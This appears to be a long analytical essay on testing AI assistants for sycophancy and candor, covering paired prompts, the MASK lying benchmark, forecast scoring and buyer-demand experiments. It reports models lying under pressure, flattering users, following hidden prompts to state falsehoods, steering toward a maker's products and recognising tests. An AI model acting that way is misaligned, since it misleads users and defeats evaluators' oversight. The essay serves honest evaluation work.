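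Two paired tests of the same product can also give very different impressions, as xAI's results for Grok 4.20 show. In the first, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for instance that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases, down from 7% for Grok 4. In the second, xAI took questions from real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and added opposite beliefs to two copies of each. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different responses in 35% of pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. A maker could truthfully advertise only the 4%, but that figure covers questions whose answers users can look up. The 35% is closer to what a buyer of credence advice needs to know.

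The 35% may include answers that weren't sycophantic. A good answer to someone who believes in aliens might cover different ground from a good answer to a sceptic, and assistants vary their answers even when the question stays the same. A tester can account for this random variation by counting the changes in each direction. Suppose that in 200 pairs the verdict stays the same 164 times, moves toward the user's view 30 times and moves away from it 6 times. Random variation would split the 36 changes about evenly, at 18 each, with a standard deviation of 3. A count of 30 is four standard deviations above 18, so the assistant is almost certainly shifting its verdicts toward the user's view, by a net 24 pairs in 200, or 12%.

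The first problem is harder because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. An assistant that becomes less sure of a diagnosis after a surgeon disagrees may be reasoning well. Varying who wrote a business plan is a cleaner test than varying the user's opinion of it, because the plan is no better just because the user wrote it.

A new version of a model can be more sycophantic than the last, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Gizmodo reported that xAI's sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for the previous Grok to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning and 0.23 without it. Grok 4.20 scored 0.04 on what appears to be the same measure. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports a rate of 0.04% on an internal test of whether the model gives up a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Scores that low give a buyer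 little basis for choosing between the models, and the card reports no test with opposite beliefs.

### What a model says under pressure

Paired prompts show that a model's answer changed, but not which of the two answers the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this that several AI makers now use. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Because a model's beliefs can't be observed directly, the test treats any answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions as a belief.

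Each example starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a pressure prompt, a human-written situation that gives it a reason to state something false. Separately, the tester asks a neutral question about the same fact three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two related questions. A second model, the judge, reads all the answers and determines what each implies about the proposition. A program then compares these results. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no settled belief, so the program doesn't count a lie.

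The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are kept private so that developers can't train on them. Ren and colleagues reported lying rates for ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers to neutral prompts (rank correlation 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60), so exam results can't replace a test of candor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly warned that stronger reasoning may make deception more sophisticated, and reported a rate of yielding to pressure of about 83% in a MASK-style experiment.

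Newer figures look far better, but they measure different things. They come from xAI's two cards; the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tested several models side by side; and Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples.

| Model | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% lies | Any contradiction of a settled belief |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% lies | The same, on a modified set of questions |
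| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% lies | Leaves out obvious role-play |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% lies | Leaves out obvious role-play |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% honest | Only questions where the tester could identify a belief |
| Highest score on the leaderboard | 96.28% honest | Treats evasion as honesty |

The fall from 27% to under 2% at xAI came with a change in the grading. The new rule excuses an answer when the model is obviously playing a role and not asserting what it believes. That is reasonable for a request to write a villain's speech. It is less clear how to grade the answer when a founder tells the assistant to act as her enthusiastic co-founder and then asks whether to sign a lease. A buyer would need both models graded under both rules to tell how much of the improvement comes from candor and how much from the new rule.

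Evasion matters more for candor than for honesty as the benchmark measures it. On the leaderboard, between about 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models with no settled belief, and Scale Labs counts them all as not lying. A model that scores 96 might therefore have told the truth 66 times in 100, evaded 30 times and lied 4 times. An assistant that is vague whenever the truth is unwelcome is shading its advice, so a tester interested in candor should ask for the three shares separately.

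Scores don't always improve with newer models either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its model weights with the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, describes it as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". When a hidden system prompt asks it to assert a falsehood, it more often complies if it judges the harm to be low. The business that deploys the assistant usually writes that prompt, and the customer, who never sees it, might think the harm greater than the model did.

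None of these rates is the share of ordinary conversations that contain a lie. The people who wrote the pressure prompts were trying to make models lie, and they tested the prompts on a list of 2024 models as they wrote them. About an eighth of the private examples test whether a model will write disinformation on request, which is serious but doesn't involve deceiving the person who asks. The most relevant type for advice makes up 27% of the private set. In these examples, the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Someone choosing an assistant for customers would learn more from the score on that type than from the total.

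The automated judge also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated pipeline's 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a model that lies in 60% of cases from one that lies in 25%, but when the rates are as close as 0.67% and 1.90%, a person should read the flagged answers.

MASK also doesn't test for omissions, which may be the most common kind of shading. Ren and colleagues deliberately limited it to false statements about verifiable facts, which also excludes matters of opinion. An assistant could list four true advantages of a second shop, omit the lease's penalty clause, and get a perfect score. The method can extend to omissions with some work. The tester asks neutrally, several times, for the main risks in the lease. She then asks as an excited founder and counts how many of those risks disappear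 from the answer.

### Scoring stated confidence

When advice is a forecast, the tester can compare the assistant's stated confidence with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

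Suppose an assistant has good grounds to estimate a 70% chance that a customer will renew her contract, but tells the founder 90% because the founder hopes for a high number. The forecast's squared error is 0.01 if the customer renews and 0.81 if she doesn't. At a 70% chance of renewal, the average is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 70% would have a squared error of 0.09 or 0.49, for an average of 0.21.

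Shading a forecast always worsens its expected Brier score by the square of the distance between the reported probability and the one the forecaster believes, so shading by 0.2 brings an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, which is why testers prefer the Brier score to simpler measures such as the share of correct calls.

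A tester needs many forecasts to detect a gap of 0.04. On a single forecast, the shaded figure beats the candid one by 0.08 if the customer renews and loses by 0.32 if she doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.18. After about 84 resolved forecasts, the expected gap equals two standard errors, but the tester still has only about an even chance of seeing a gap that large. Raising that chance to four in five takes about 170 forecasts. Smaller amounts of shading are much harder to detect. If the shaded figure is 80% rather than 90%, the expected gap reaches two standard errors only after 336 forecasts, and if it is 75%, after 1,344.

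If an assistant's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the founder needs only about 21 of them to find out that 90% is too high. She needs more to show that 70% would have been the better figure. Neither result shows whether the assistant is shading its forecasts or is just bad at forecasting, so she should also ask for the same forecast while posing as a neutral stranger. If the assistant tells the stranger 70% and the founder 90%, she has found the shading before anybody knows whether the customer renewed. The outcomes then show which figure was closer.

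All of this assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Eighty-four renewal forecasts for shops on the same street, made just before the main employer closes, provide much less evidence than 84 independent forecasts would.

Makers more often publish calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, xAI reports an error of 0.19 for Grok 4.20, 0.26 for a version of Grok 4.20 that uses several agents at once, and 0.58 for Grok 4. These scores measure overconfidence but not sycophancy, because the exam questions don't come from a user hoping for a particular answer. An assistant can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If 70% of all customers renew, an assistant that gives every customer a 70% chance of renewing is perfectly calibrated,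 but it doesn't help the founder tell which customers are more likely to renew.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that makers should judge factual accuracy by calibration and forecasting scores instead of raters' approval. They also propose checking whether a model's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities when a tester reframes the question.

### Advice that never resolves

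When nobody can check the advice, as with praise for a novel, a tester can still collect opinions. To get honest ones, she can use payment rules that economists have devised to reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer.

One approach is peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It pays each respondent according to how well her answer predicts someone else's. Suppose 30% of business plans have a serious flaw, and a reviewer sees a flaw in 80% of the flawed plans and, mistakenly, in 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a second reviewer sees a flaw is then 64% if the first reviewer saw one and 16% if she didn't. The tester converts the first reviewer's report into the corresponding forecast, 64% or 16%, and gives it a Brier score against what the second reviewer reports. A reviewer who sees a flaw and reports it has an expected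 penalty of 0.23. If she calls the plan sound to be polite, her expected penalty is 0.46, because the tester scores her on a forecast of 16% when the true chance was 64%.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the tester to know these error rates. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. She scores higher if her answer is more common than the group predicted, and if her predictions are accurate. If 40% of editors call a novel good when the group on average predicted 25%, those editors score the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The other 60%, when the group predicted 75%, score −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who likes the novel therefore expects more people to like it than the rest of the group expects, so she does best by saying she likes it.

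Both rules assume that respondents form their opinions separately, so that the truth is the main reason for two of them to agree. Replacing the editors with 100 copies of an assistant would break this assumption, since copies of one model agree because of their shared training. If all the copies call every plan sound, each receives the 16% forecast, and no other copy ever reports a flaw. Their penalty is then only 0.03, while honest reviewers average 0.16, so the payment rule would rank the flattering copies above the honest reviewers. Under Prelec's rule, every copy calls the plan sound and correctly predicts that the rest will do the same, so no answer is surprisingly common and the tester learns nothing. Human reviewers could also cheat either rule, but they would have to coordinate.

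Mixing assistants from different companies helps only partly, since different models make many of the same mistakes. The payment also has no effect on an assistant unless its maker uses the score in training. These rules are therefore probably most useful for paying a panel of human experts, whose verdicts the tester can compare with the assistant's.

### How many trials

Suppose a tester gives an assistant 300 planted flaws and it reports every one. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials, so getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

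One percent may not be low enough. An assistant that reviews 100,000 forecasts a month with a 1% failure rate shades 1,000 of them.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent. Three hundred trials made by rewording 30 forecasts ten times each give much less evidence than 300 separate forecasts. In the worst case, the assistant treats all ten versions alike, and the tester has only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of 9.5%. She should also draw the cases from the kind of advice the assistant will give, because 300 clean forecasts don't show whether it is candid about contracts.

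Selective reporting can also invalidate this arithmetic. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through any one set of 300 fresh trials without a failure. If its maker runs 20 sets and publishes only the best, the published set has a 63% chance of showing no failures. A tester should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. This is one reason it matters who does the testing, which is a question for certification.

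### Where the tests fall short

A test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs depends on what counts as a belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs. To support their approach, they report that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This agreement is not fully independent evidence, though, because the same training shaped both the model's answers and its reports about them.

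The practical weakness of these tests is that an assistant can pass them by shading its advice consistently. Suppose a maker trains an assistant to rate the maker's own accounting software above its rivals. The assistant recommends the software both to a founder under pressure and to a stranger who asks neutrally. If the neutral answer is taken as the assistant's "belief", comparing the two answers reveals no lie. Paired prompts that vary the user's opinion also miss the bias. A covert shopper whose business plainly needs a rival's product would catch it, as would paired prompts that swap the names of the two products. Sycophancy is easier to find than steering because users' wishes change between conversations, while the maker's interests stay the same.

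Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so.

Test prompts also differ from real use in length, stakes and the assistant's task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK honesty scores with how often each won a social-deduction game as the impostor, who wins by deceiving the other players, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence against MASK, because with 12 models a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, and winning takes skill at deception as well as willingness. Still, a good score on single questions cannot be assumed to carry over to long tasks with other people.

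It is also uncertain how well test scores predict harm. Naveed and Fain's four versions of GPT-5.4-mini differed enormously when a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, but people who discussed policy with them changed their opinions at rates that did not differ significantly between versions. In a second study, people revised emails using the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. With about 50 people per version, modest effects could easily have gone undetected. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely than those using the default to end up less confident in their opinions, which may be a benefit of candor that few of them would have asked for.

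Testers can narrow the gap by starting from real questions, as xAI did for its test with opposite beliefs. They could take a sample of founders' requests, remove every sign of what each founder hoped to hear, run both versions through the assistant and count the verdicts that change. The assistant's maker has the records this requires, but an outside tester would have to get them from the maker or ask users to donate their conversations, and the users who volunteer may not be the ones the assistant flatters most.

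## Finding out whether buyers will pay for candor

A maker whose assistant passes every test for candor may still lose customers, because people can value honesty in general but dislike a particular honest answer. Before spending money on candor, the maker needs to know whether people say they want honest advice, whether they like it when they get it, and whether they will pay for it. The maker can easily mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another.

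### What people say they want

People say they want honesty. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people were asked what they expect of AI and mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Such wishes also seem to last. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had described their ideal assistant in 2023. Two years later, 92% agreed that their description still fitted, although the share who used AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

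People have no money at stake when they give these answers, and the answers don't predict well how they rate assistants. When the same 530 people compared four assistants without knowing which was which, they tended to rate the more sycophantic ones higher. Each extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, among assistant responses of similar length, specificity and tone.

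People may rate flattery highly because they enjoy it or because they mistake it for honesty. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* gives some support to the second explanation, since its participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they valued the assistant for those qualities, they wanted candor and thought they had it. Better information could help the maker of a candid assistant win over buyers who mistake flattery for honesty, but not those who simply like praise.

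### Whether people like candid advice

Three sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer advice that takes their side. The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* added a third, for a total of 2,405. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic adviser 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it, a difference of 0.61 points on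 a seven-point scale in the live conversations.

In the added experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but sycophancy raised their ratings there too.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a stock fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in most cases then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either the default or one told to help people feel confident in their leaning. The extra sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 and enjoyment by 0.03 on a five-point scale. It also made participants 1.5 percentage points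 less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, which 65% did on average, though this result was only marginally significant.

Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant was the least popular of the four they tested, although it kept to correct answers under pressure far more often than the default. The 200 people who discussed policy questions trusted it less than the default and rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction on five-point scales, after adjustment. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default.

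| Experiment | People | Models | Advice compared | Subject | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | GPT-4o | Disapproving against endorsing | Personal conflicts | Endorsing |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Default against more sycophantic | 30 economic decisions | Default, slightly |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy-first, default, two sycophantic versions | Three policy questions | Anything but accuracy-first |
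| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Llama 3.1 | Original against versions trained on users' ratings | Open conversation | The trained versions, which were more sycophantic |

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving assistant with one that endorsed users about as often as the leading products do. Naveed and Fain compared their accuracy-first version with an ordinary default. In both cases, people preferred what the market already supplies. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default chatbot with a more sycophantic version. The default was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the other version raised this to 77%.

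On this reading, approval rises as an assistant moves from candor toward the present default, then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that makers may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. OpenAI seems to have exceeded that amount in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic, which it then withdrew.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not want more sycophancy than the default, but the study did not offer them less, so a maker can't cite it as evidence that users want candor.

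The subject of the advice probably also matters. People discussing a quarrel have their self-respect at stake, while someone who earns a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to prefer useful help. On tasks with a right answer, the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, though the difference was not always significant, and left people more certain of their answers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may work differently when a decision involves someone's identity or pride.

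It is also unclear whether people disliked the candid advice or how the assistant delivered it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. An assistant that disapproves every time isn't candid, since some of the 800 people must have behaved well. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to stay respectful, but participants still gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The study's design doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement.

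I would not count on a warmer tone to make buyers accept a candid assistant. In the one direct test, Cheng and colleagues gave both the endorsing and the disapproving replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on perceived quality or on willingness to return.

A better experiment would let the same person compare several styles directly. The final study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is a good template. Its 500 participants describe a personal situation, talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, labeled Model A, B and C, and choose which one to continue with. If people had no preference, about 167 would choose each style, and a count of 188 or more would be at least two standard deviations above that. To learn about candor, the tester should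 add an assistant that is warm and says what it believes is true, including that the user was right when she was.

### What makers supply

We can also look at what AI companies have chosen to sell. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its enhanced version. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase is not statistically significant. At that pace, the average model would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the enhanced version.

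These figures come from first replies to short messages about economic decisions, so they may not hold for long conversations about a marriage or a novel. They are still mildly reassuring about the future, since AI makers don't seem to be competing to flatter users more.

The 54 assistants are weaker evidence about the demand for candor. If nobody wanted a candid assistant, we would expect to find none among them. But Akerlof's argument about used cars implies the same result if many people want one and can't recognise it, because a maker who supplied it would bear the cost and share the reward with its rivals.

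### Getting people to bid honestly

Ratings don't show how much people would pay for candor. Researchers could ask directly in a survey, but respondents have no reason to answer carefully, and some will name a low figure hoping for a low price.

Economists often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. A buyer states the most she would pay for a month's use of an assistant, and the experimenter then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing. Her bid affects whether she buys, but not the price.

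If she bids $6, which is the assistant's full value to her, her expected gain is $1.80. If she bids $9, she also buys when the price falls between $6 and $9. This happens three times in ten and loses her $1.50 on average, so her expected gain drops to $1.35. If she bids $4, she misses the chance to buy at prices between $4 and $6. These come up twice in ten draws and would gain her $1 on average, so her expected gain is $1.60. She does best by bidding exactly what the assistant is worth to her.

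Kirk and colleagues used a version of this procedure. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from four assistants side by side and picked a favorite. She then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most she would pay, from $0 to $10, for a weekly subscription to each. She did this for four subjects, including her emotional wellbeing. The researchers hid the assistants' names and changed them each time.

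Bids for the two assistants that the researchers had trained on people's ratings were 43 and 33 cents a week higher than bids for the original model. Bids for an assistant that received a written description of the user were 22 cents a week lower than for the original.

The bids were hypothetical, so participants had no financial reason to bid honestly, and the order of the assistants is probably more reliable than the amounts. Participants gave their highest bid and highest rating to the same assistant 72% of the time. Bids and ratings matched behavior, such as which assistant a participant spoke to first or wrote to most, only 30% to 39% of the time. A maker may therefore find that people bid most for one assistant but use another more.

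If bids rose in proportion to ratings, sycophancy accounted for roughly 8 cents a week of the premium. Training raised sycophancy by half a point, and each point was associated with 2.25 rating points, so sycophancy added about 1.1 of the 4.3 to 5.8 points by which the trained assistants outscored the original. By the same method, giving specific advice instead of generalities accounted for about 17 cents. These are correlations, so the split could easily be wrong, but it suggests that a candid maker could make up for the loss of flattery by making its assistant's advice more specific.

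A test of candor also needs to account for length. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, so a candid assistant might lose just because its answers are shorter.

Simulating the bidders might save makers money, but it is a poor way to find the minority who would pay for candor. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's own profile. Its overall ranking of the four assistants nearly matched the participants' ranking, but it was much worse at predicting individual preferences. After reading a participant's actual conversations, it identified her favorite assistant 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 69% for her own ratings.

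### A worked example

To adapt this method to candor, a tester would build a candid and a default version of the same assistant, matched for length and tone. Each participant would get real money and bid on both versions, and one of the two bids, chosen at random, would count. The bids below are invented, in dollars a month.

| Bidder | Candid version | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 20 |
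| Lawyer | 24 | 18 |
| Shop owner | 18 | 16 |
| Personal user 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Personal user 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Personal user 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Personal user 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Personal user 5 | 9 | 10 |
| **Average** | **13.00** | **12.50** |

The average premium for candor is 50 cents, but no bidder's premium in the table is close to that. The three people who use the assistant for work would pay $6 more for candor on average, and the five personal users would pay $2.80 less. Eight bidders are also too few to distinguish a 50-cent average from zero. With premiums this varied, the tester would need about 450 bidders.

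A positive average doesn't make candor profitable either. If the maker sells only the candid version, its best price is $18, which three people pay, for $54. If it sells only the default version, its best price is $8, which all eight pay, for $64. It earns the most, nearly $76, by selling both, with the candid version just under $14 and the default at $8. The accountant and the lawyer then buy the candid version, and the other six buy the default. So a maker that offers everyone the same assistant may have a good commercial reason to shade, even when some customers would pay a lot for candor.

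The tester should then show participants how many planted flaws each version missed and collect a second round of bids. If the personal users' average discount for candor shrinks from $2.80 to 80 cents, about $2 of it came from misjudging which assistant was more useful, and the remaining 80 cents reflects what they like. A maker can hope to win back that $2 with better information, if buyers believe it.

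Even real bids after a short conversation mostly measure first impressions, and a longer trial might not reveal the benefits of candor. In Naveed and Fain's email study of 198 participants, those who used the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 9 for the default, but the two groups' emails were of similar quality. People who do more work for no visible gain have little reason to pay extra.

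### Choice experiments

Another common method is the choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in price and other features. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much a feature is worth. If adding a feature raises the chance that people choose a plan by as much as a $4 price cut would, the feature is worth $4 to them.

*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) used this method with 1,989 Americans to estimate demand for assistants that help with administration, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. The assistant's purpose mattered most, with practical uses ranked highest and romance lowest. Making an assistant free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance. Privacy and personalization also affected demand.

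Participants also thought other people were more interested in these assistants than they themselves were, and the gap was largest for the least respectable purposes. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that embarrassment makes people understate their interest. If they are right, surveys will overstate the size of the market for serious advice relative to the market for comfort.

Two larger experiments include accuracy or performance as a feature. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned to offer 2,310 students in six European countries subscription plans that differ in price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to give about 5,000 American adults ten choices each between assistants that differ in provider, performance and monthly fee. Neither study's registration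 reports results. Accuracy also differs from candor, and a student who would pay for fewer factual errors might not pay to hear that her essay is weak.

A researcher could add candor to the features listed in a choice experiment, but participants would take each description as true, so they would be valuing an assistant they knew to be candid. People who bid without any description value the conversation and may not notice candor. Buyers in a real market see a claim they only partly believe, so the premium a maker can collect probably lies between the estimates from these two methods.

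### Who would pay

Candor is worth most to people who bear the cost of bad advice. Suppose one contract in ten contains a mistake that will cost $5,000, and that a default assistant misses 45% of these mistakes while a candid one misses 20%. With the candid assistant, a firm that checks 200 contracts a year would catch five more mistakes and save $25,000. Someone who signs one contract a year would save $125 on average. If the firm pays a lawyer $300 to look into each false alarm, about 83 extra false alarms a year would cancel its saving.

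Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel is in a different position, partly because flattery can harm somebody else. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a candid reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The person who didn't get an apology is not the customer, so the price the customer will pay doesn't reflect that loss. No candor premium can correct this, so regulators have a reason to take an interest even in markets where users are content.

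Some indirect evidence suggests that people want advice most where they would have reason to value candor. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or a later one. Participants were more likely to want help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. Talking to the default chatbot also moved people who used AI at least once a week further from their initial leaning than it moved occasional users. But people who listed sycophancy among their concerns about AI responded no differently from anyone else. A maker looking for customers who will pay for candor shouldn't assume that those customers are the people who complain about flattery.

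People may also hold back where bad advice would do them the most harm. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as give advice. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health, mental health and professional work. They were also more willing when they trusted the agent and when they expected to save money. Proven candor might raise demand in the areas where people hold back, but part of the reluctance had other causes, such as the worry that handing over a task would make it less fulfilling.

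Firms look like the most promising customers, since they bear large losses and can afford to test assistants. But the person who pays for an assistant is usually not the person who uses it. Suppose a purchasing manager runs a two-week trial of two assistants and asks staff which they prefer. If her staff resemble Naveed and Fain's participants, she will buy the more sycophantic one. She should instead test both on work with planted flaws, and ask the people who answer for mistakes, such as the head of the legal department, what a lower failure rate is worth.

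Firms also buy assistants to talk to their customers, and they may want less candor from these assistants. A bank could pay a premium for candid advice on its own loans and, in a separate contract, for an assistant that describes its credit cards generously to the public.

The experiments above studied individuals choosing for themselves, so they can't settle how firms behave. A maker that claims business customers pay for its candor should be able to produce better evidence than its total sales to businesses, which also reflect capability, security and price. The most convincing evidence would be sales records from customers who could choose between a candid and a default version at different prices, showing how many paid more for candor and how many renewed. It would also be some evidence if buyers set a maximum rate of shading in their tender documents and rejected bids that exceeded it.

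## Signals and published commitments

A buyer who only half believes that an assistant is candid will pay only part of what candor is worth to her. To charge the full value, the maker has to do something that would be too expensive to imitate for a rival whose assistant shades the truth. Economists call such an act a signal.

### Spence's condition

Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using job applicants whose ability employers can't see. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs 0.5 for the able worker and 1 for the less able one, who finds studying harder. Education doesn't raise either worker's output. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't study. The able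 worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so she does, and employers end up paying each worker what that worker is worth. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would separate the two types of worker in the same way.

The same reasoning applies to makers. Let P be the premium a maker earns once buyers believe its advice is candid, C the cost of a signal to a candid maker, and S its cost to a maker that shades its advice. When C < P < S, a candid maker gains by sending the signal and a shading maker would lose, so buyers can use it to tell the two apart.

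On the standard figures, the premium is at most 5 per buyer, of which 3 remains after the extra cost of candor. A signal therefore has to cost a shading maker more than 5. It must also cost a candid maker less than 3, or that maker would do better to give up candor. If the premium later rises to 10, a shading maker would gain by sending a signal that costs it 7.

Everyone can see the statement "our assistant is honest," but it is cheap talk and not a credible signal, because a dishonest maker can say it too. A blunt tone is just as easy to observe and copy. A maker can add one with a line of hidden instructions and still steer users toward its own products.

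### Published specifications

Some makers publish a document describing how their assistants are supposed to behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution. Anyone can read these documents, and a shading maker could write one just as easily as a candid maker. Publishing hurts the shading maker more only if somebody later catches its assistant breaking the document.

Suppose a maker has 100,000 subscribers and earns an extra 5 a month from each if it is believed, or 500,000 a month in total. If exposure would cost it 4 million, publishing a false specification is unprofitable only when the detection rate is above 12.5% a month. At 2%, the expected loss is 80,000 a month, so a maker that shades its advice should publish the same document as a candid one. The candid maker also bears some risk of exposure, because its assistant will sometimes break the rules by accident.

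The wording of a commitment affects how often testers detect violations. No single test can refute "the assistant is honest", but a tester with paired prompts can check "the assistant gives the same verdict on a plan whoever wrote it" for a few dollars. Someone judging a specification should look for sentences that an outsider could show to be false and ignore the rest.

A specification also describes only what its maker intends. OpenAI's February 2025 *Model Spec* prohibited sycophancy, but two months later the company released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for being sycophantic. The specification still gave critics a written standard to hold OpenAI to.

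### Publishing failures and opening models

Outsiders can't see the failures that a maker doesn't publish. In theory, this needn't matter. Suppose three makers have shading rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and buyers assume 20% for each when they see no figures. The best maker gains by publishing its 10%. Buyers then assume an average of 25% for the other two, so the maker with 20% publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the third has a rate of 30%.

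The argument holds only if nobody can fake the figures, makers share a common test, and buyers know that every maker has a result to hide. Makers use different tests and grading rules, and most buyers have never heard of any of them. Anthropic's published admission about the honesty of Claude Mythos 5.1 may therefore cost it sales to a rival that published nothing. A less candid maker can also copy the practice easily by admitting small faults, or faults that users have already found. An admission is most informative when nobody else would have discovered the failure.

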